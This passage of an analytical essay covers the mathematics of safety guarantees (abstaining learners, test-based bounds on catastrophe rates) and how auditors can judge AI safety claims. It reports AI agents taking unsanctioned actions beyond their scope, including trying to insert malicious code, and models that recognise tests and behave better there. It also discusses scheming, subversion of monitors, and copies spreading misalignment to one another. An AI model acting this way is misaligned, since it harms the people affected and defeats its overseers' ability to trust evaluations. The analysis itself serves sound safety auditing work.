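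The guarantee depends on bounded losses. Suppose the default has a reward of 1, α is 0.1 and an untried action might lose 5 million. The learner would have to take the default about 50 million times before it could try that action once. If the default has a reward of 0, as abstaining does in Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner's budget for losses never grows. Their model can allow unbounded losses only because it limits how fast the reward changes with the input.

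Later versions make the constraint stricter. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their averages. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every round to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so the learner cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial. Returning to the default is also a less reliable remedy when actions change the situation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, a delivery van that goes back to its usual driving style after a wrong turn is still on the wrong road.

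### Predicting only when sure

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that either predicts an output or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run must be within ε of the truth, even if an adversary picks the inputs. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit. After each one, the learner sees the true output, possibly with noise.

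The simplest method keeps a list of all the rules that could be true. If they all give the same answer for an input, the learner predicts that answer. If they differ, it abstains, sees the correct answer and crosses off at least one rule, so with N rules it abstains at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one troublemaker, who starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is present. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner therefore abstains at most 379 times, and whenever it does predict whether there will be a fight, it is right.

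The limit on abstentions can be much higher for other problems. For a weighted sum of d features, it is d without noise but of order d³/ε⁴ with noise. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, d³/ε⁴ is 10 million. Other rules require several yes-or-no conditions to all hold. If there are 40 possible conditions, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain about a million times.

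Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners between these extremes. Allowing a single mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose there are a million rules with yes-or-no answers. The learner can follow the majority whenever fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 rules. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000, after which the learner predicts only when all the rules agree. It therefore abstains at most about 2,000 times, compared with up to 999,999 times if no mistakes are allowed, though this reduction is no help if the one mistake is catastrophic.

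*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) assumes that most of the difficulty comes from inputs that an adversary slips into a stream of ordinary ones. It counts mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on ordinary ones. If the class of possible rules has VC dimension 10, a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs makes at most about 480 mistakes in a million decisions and, on average, abstains on at most two ordinary inputs.

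If the learner does not know this distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the achievable limits are of order

mistakes: T^a

abstentions on ordinary inputs: d × T^(1−a)

for any a from 0 up to but not including 1, where d is the VC dimension. They also prove that the hardest problems allow nothing better. At a = 0, this means that to push the expected number of mistakes below a certain constant, a learner must abstain on a constant share of ordinary inputs. The limits are the same, up to constant factors, when the learner never sees the answer after abstaining.

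### Rejecting unusual test inputs

Selective classification starts from a fixed set of labelled training examples. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets an adversary replace any number of test inputs after seeing the classifier. One of the paper's examples is a program that was trained to read lung scans before 2019 and is then given scans from patients with COVID-19.

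The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h. It then looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs where the two differ. It repeats this until it finds no such rule. The true rule is always a candidate, so the search can't end while h is still wrong on many of the accepted inputs.

With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of test inputs it misclassifies and the share of unaltered inputs it rejects are at most about

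√(2d × log₂(2n) / n)

with high probability, whatever the adversary does. For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, this is 2%. The total share of rejected inputs has no such limit, because the adversary may have altered all of them. It can exceed 2% by at most the share that the adversary changed.

A 2% error rate allows 20,000 errors in a million decisions, which is far too many when errors are catastrophic. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some problems need on the order of d/ε² examples to reach a combined rate of ε, which is 10^13 examples for d = 10 and ε = one in a million. The algorithm also needs the test inputs in a batch, because a cluster of scans may be suspicious even when each scan looks normal. This suits a hospital that can review the day's scans overnight, but not a car that must act on each input as it arrives.

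Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give abstaining a fixed cost c, while an error costs 1. Their method chooses where to abstain by minimising the worst loss under any rule that fits the training data. The expected loss per test input is at most

c × D + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

where D is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. There is no separate limit on abstentions, but each one adds c to the loss. With the same d and n, the second term is 0.0004. If an error costs 5 million instead of 1, it becomes about 2,150 per decision.

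### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the guarantees in Liaw and Plaut's model require that abstaining be safe for every input. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) gives examples where this is reasonable. A diagnostic program can request more laboratory tests, and a bank's telephone system can pass a caller to a human operator rather than risk cancelling the wrong card. In both cases someone else then deals with the problem.

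Declining to act can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops in the middle lane of a motorway. Suppose a car abstains on 4.6% of a million decisions, as the algorithm would with Cauchy inputs, and each stop has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fatal collision. The expected number of collisions is 4.6, compared with one catastrophe for the system in the running example, which never abstains. For the chance of any such collision to be at most 1%, the risk per stop would have to be below about one in 4.6 million.

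The regret bound fails in this case because it counts an unnecessary abstention as a loss of at most 1, while stopping on the motorway instead of driving on may cause a loss in the millions. Adding a fixed penalty for abstaining would not fix this, since stopping in a car park does almost no harm. The model also assumes that the next input is independent of the learner's choice, but a car that stops on a motorway is still there at the next decision. If either stopping or driving on could be disastrous and the learner cannot tell which, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

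A medical alarm that does nothing stays silent even when a patient's heart stops. Its designers can make it sound by default instead, but nurses may start to ignore it if it sounds too often. Likewise, a car could pull onto the hard shoulder by default. This is safer than stopping in its lane, but the car must find the shoulder, check for traffic and steer across in a situation it has just classed as unfamiliar.

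## Judging a guarantee before relying on it

A hospital or carmaker that buys a learning system is more likely to get a claim such as "There was no catastrophe in 10 million test interactions, so the system is safe for a billion" than a theorem with stated assumptions, which buyers seldom see. Suppose, as in the running example, that each interaction is one decision worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of 5 million. The buyer can check this claim by asking how large the test was, whether its inputs resemble those in use, whether failures cluster, who estimated that loss, and whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

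### From 10 million interactions to a billion

If 10 million interactions pass without a catastrophe, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that the catastrophe rate is at most 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a billion interactions would produce about 300 catastrophes, with losses of 1.5 billion against a gain of 1 billion, so the test does not even rule out a net loss.

The figure of 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast, but dangerous systems can easily pass a test of this size. A system with a true rate of one catastrophe in 10 million interactions has a 37% chance of passing and would then cause about 100 catastrophes over a billion interactions. For an observer who starts out considering all failure rates equally likely, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only about a 1% chance of a billion clean interactions after this test.

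The seller also has to say what "safe" means. If it means at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe in the billion interactions, the test needs about 300 billion clean interactions, 30,000 times as many as the seller ran. The test the seller ran would support the same promise for a deployment of about 33,000 interactions.

### Inputs that become more common in use

All these figures assume that inputs in use come from the same distribution as inputs in the test. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an input x in the test and p₁(x) its probability in use, and let h(x) be 1 if the input causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, then

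Σ p₁(x) h(x) ≤ M × Σ p₀(x) h(x)

If the catastrophe rate in use is at most M times the rate in the test, the bound of 3/n becomes 3M/n. With M = 10, a test of 10 million interactions without a catastrophe cannot rule out 3,000 catastrophes in a billion interactions in use.

M is hard to estimate because it depends on the single input whose likelihood rises most from test to use. Comparing whole categories of input gives only a lower limit on M. If interactions with open internet access make up 0.1% of the test and 10% of use, some input must be at least 100 times as likely in use, and the bound rises to 30,000 catastrophes or more. Long interactions make the problem worse because the ratios for the separate steps multiply. If each of 20 steps is 1.5 times as likely in use, the whole sequence is about 3,300 times as likely.

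A tester can reduce M by choosing the test inputs differently. If half of the test interactions had internet access, M would be at most 2 whatever share of interactions had access in actual use, provided that the mix within each category stayed the same.

For inputs the test could not contain, p₀(x) is zero and no value of M is large enough. If η is the share of such inputs in use, and M holds for all the others, the bound on the catastrophe rate is

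3M/n + η

With M = 10 and η at one in a million, this allows 4,000 catastrophes in a billion interactions. A thousand of them would come from inputs that the test provides no evidence about, and a longer test of the same kind would not reduce that number.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. This is a good way to reduce η, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

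### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share its flaws, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too. Suppose 1,000 copies each make a million decisions, one per round, and each decision has a catastrophe rate of 3 in 10 million. The expected number of catastrophes is 300, however the failures are related. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies in the same round. If the rounds are independent, the variance of the total is about

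300 × (1 + 999ρ)

At ρ = 0, the copies fail independently. At ρ = 1, they all fail in the same rounds, for example because the same news or software update reaches them all at once.

| | Independent copies | Copies that always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes in a billion decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 17 | 548 |
| Chance of no catastrophe | about 10^−130 | 74% |
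| Chance of 1,000 or more | practically zero | 26% |
| Chance of passing the test of 10 million | 5% | 99.7% |

The last row assumes that the tester also ran 1,000 copies, for 10,000 rounds. If copies always fail together, those 10 million interactions amount to only 10,000 independent trials. The 3/n bound then allows 300 bad rounds in the deployment, or 300,000 catastrophes. Real copies will usually fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, but even a correlation of 1% more than triples the standard deviation, to 57.

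A failure may also spread from one copy to another. An expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* imagines a model that very rarely turns against people and then repeats the argument that persuaded it to the other copies. The expert thinks such a failure would be hard to rule out by studying one model, and suggests using different models with uncorrelated flaws. But different models may still fail together, as separately written programs often did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

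### Who estimated the cost

The buyer's decision depends on the cost of a catastrophe, which the seller's claim omits. If the deployment has 300 catastrophes, it breaks even when each costs about 3.3 million, loses 500 million when each costs 5 million, and loses 14 billion when each costs 50 million. The buyer should ask who chose any cost estimate, which accidents it came from and whether it includes harm to outsiders. A liability limit in the contract caps what the seller pays but not the damage. If losses are heavy-tailed, past accidents do not show the maximum damage either.

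In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would accept some expected damage from AI training if it stayed well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay. thezvi considers unbounded damage very different. An auditor can partly check the first condition by asking for insurance or assets. To cover 300 catastrophes at 5 million each, the seller would need 1.5 billion.

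A guarantee also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The same post argues that a harmful attempt should count as an incident even if somebody prevents the harm. Suppose people have a 99% chance of stopping each harmful attempt during a test. A system could make 300 attempts and still have a 5% chance of causing no harm. If people watch the system less closely once it is in use, most of those attempts might succeed.

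### Systems that recognise a test

The audit has so far assumed that the system treats a test input and the same input in use alike. A capable model may notice that it is in a test and behave better there. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test interactions and never fails in those. Only the remaining (1 − a)n interactions are evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − a)n)

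If the system recognises 90% of the 10 million interactions as tests, the results can't rule out a rate of 3,000 catastrophes per billion interactions. If it recognises 99%, they can't rule out 30,000, and if it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. This factor multiplies with the one for distribution shift, so if the system recognises 90% and M = 10, the limit is also 30,000.

Recognition can also bias a test the other way. A model that thinks its surroundings are fictional may do things it would not do if it knew that real people were involved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes harmful behaviour by AI agents during a test in its *Incident Report* (2026), which leaves this possibility open. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed in a fictional scenario, and it describes its analysis so far as mixed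 and ongoing. An auditor therefore can't use the report to estimate the value of a, or even to decide in which direction to correct the result.

Some developers plan to measure recognition. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting specific blocking thresholds. A simple measure is how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This gives only a lower limit on *a*, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

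A better check compares behaviour in obvious tests with behaviour in tests that look like ordinary use. If a minor kind of misbehaviour occurs in 1% of obvious tests and 2% of disguised ones, about 2,300 interactions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For catastrophes with rates of 1 and 2 in 10 million, it would take about 235 million of each. An auditor will therefore usually have to measure minor misbehaviour and assume that recognising a test affects serious misbehaviour in the same way. A deceptive model might behave well in every minor matter, in which case this comparison would not detect it.

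### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's incident came from a single evaluation in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

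The usual unit for a failure rate would be the run, since a single run can contain several actions. If the runs were independent, the rates and their exact binomial intervals would be:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
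| All | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The runs were not independent, though. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained line of activity, and it also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In the extreme case where one agent set off everything else, the evaluation contains a single original event in 122 runs, and the rate of such events would be 0.8%, with an interval from 0.02% to 4.5%. The interval of 4.0% to 14.6% is therefore too narrow, and AISI's summary does not give enough detail about the links between runs to calculate a better one.

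A security alert drew attention to this evaluation, so its failure rate is probably higher than the average across AISI's evaluations. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed, and the results could show how large the difference is.

The test conditions rule out a direct estimate for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, although agents sometimes did so even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody can buy the models in this configuration. Ordinary use therefore consists almost entirely of situations that the test did not contain, so η is close to 1 and the formula for distribution shift gives no useful bound.

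If one interaction in 100,000 in some deployment closely resembled AISI's test, and agents misbehaved in 8.2% of those, those interactions alone would produce about 0.8 unsanctioned actions per million interactions. This is close to the catastrophe rate in the running example, but few of the actions would be catastrophes, and the one-in-100,000 figure is only an illustration. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

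The evidence does refute the claim that these models never take such actions without specific prompting, since one clear case is enough. The absence of harm in 122 runs is weak evidence of safety, because the 3/n bound still allows a harm rate of about 2.4%. According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was also narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

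Published incident reports are even harder to turn into rates. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes six cases that OpenAI released together. OpenAI warned that the list was incomplete and that the cases should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave. A reader who sees only the six cases cannot tell whether they came from closer to 10,000 interactions or 10 billion, and those two rates would call for very different responses.

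### What safety cases promise

Developers increasingly describe their assurances as safety cases, or structured arguments for safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This requirement does not specify whether the conclusion is a probability, a threshold or a judgement in words.

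In 2024, Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world was probably infeasible. It still wanted a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe. The arguments it published were sketches, and it expected a full safety case to need far more detailed quantitative assessments and perhaps hundreds of pages.

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* for dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of its own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders can see who will decide, but the threshold is stated only in words, with no rate that could later turn out to be wrong.

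The September 2026 guidelines are meant to produce a reasoned argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so even a complete safety case of this kind would not support the claim about a billion interactions. In thezvi's view, following the guidelines fully would be far better than current practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

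By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described safety reviews for deployment. At each stage, the company judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It organises the protections in four layers, so that if one fails, others may prevent or limit the harm. The value of this arrangement depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If each layer failed once in 100 times, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. If the same cause were behind every failure, they would fail together once in 100 times, a million times as often. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its containment system, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. To support the lower figure, however, it would need evidence of how often layers fail together, such as how often a model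 that escapes containment also goes undetected.

An auditor can examine the parts of such an argument separately. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
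2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim about internal deployment is a clean run, so the auditor can calculate a bound for it. If monitors would catch a share d of attempts and caught none in n interactions, the rate of attempts is at most about

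3 / (dn)

With 10 million interactions and d = 50%, this is 6 in 10 million. Calculating it requires a value for d, so the claim about internal deployment depends on the claim about detection. The claim about evaluations depends on how often the model recognises that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deep and lasting access to a developer's systems to verify such claims. This seems right, because outsiders can't see d or the recognition rate.

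### The case for and against demanding numbers

A numerical guarantee is worth demanding mainly because experience can contradict it. Suppose a developer promises a catastrophe rate of at most one in 10 million, and three independent catastrophes occur in the first million interactions. If the promise were true, the chance of three or more would be below one in 5,000. A promise that catastrophes are "sufficiently minimized" allows no comparable test. A buyer can also multiply a rate by the length of the deployment to bound the expected number of catastrophes, and compare developers who state their rates under the same assumptions.

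Stating a guarantee as a number also makes it clear how little a short test proves. This matters for proposals to halt development whenever outside auditors find a company's safety case unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements and companies to face strong pressure to continue, so that dangerous models go ahead with the auditors' approval. Westover also worries that some companies would be treated more leniently than others, which agreed numerical limits would make harder.

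However, Westover's main objection applies to numbers as well. If nobody knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, a demand for a probability may only produce a guess with decimal places. The weak point is usually the assumptions, as the following inequality makes clear:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe, if the assumptions hold) + P(some assumption fails)

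Even if an argument gives one in 100 million for the first term, a 1% chance that an important assumption is false means the argument supports a bound of only about 1%, and further testing under the same assumptions would hardly change that. A developer who must give a figure may also be tempted to choose convenient values for M, d or the recognition rate. Readers who would have questioned that choice if it were explained in words may not notice it behind a precise total.

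Westover adds that even a perfect forecast of the harm from deploying a model would leave out other dangers, such as theft of the model or the methods used to build it. A low estimate for one risk can distract from risks that nobody has estimated.

Demanding numbers for the parts of the argument seems more useful than demanding a single probability of catastrophe. Developers can count test interactions, failures and prevented attempts. They can estimate, with ranges, how many planted failures their monitors catch and how often their models recognise a test. An auditor can put these figures into the bounds above and see which one weakens the guarantee most. If a developer can't bound M or the share of inputs that the test could not contain, the claim about a billion interactions has no numerical support, and the auditor should not assume favourable values.

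Regulators could also refuse to accept claimed failure rates below a set limit, as the British nuclear guidelines did at one failure in 10,000 demands. A developer could still argue that its system is much safer, but the buyer would have to plan for the failure rate at that limit.
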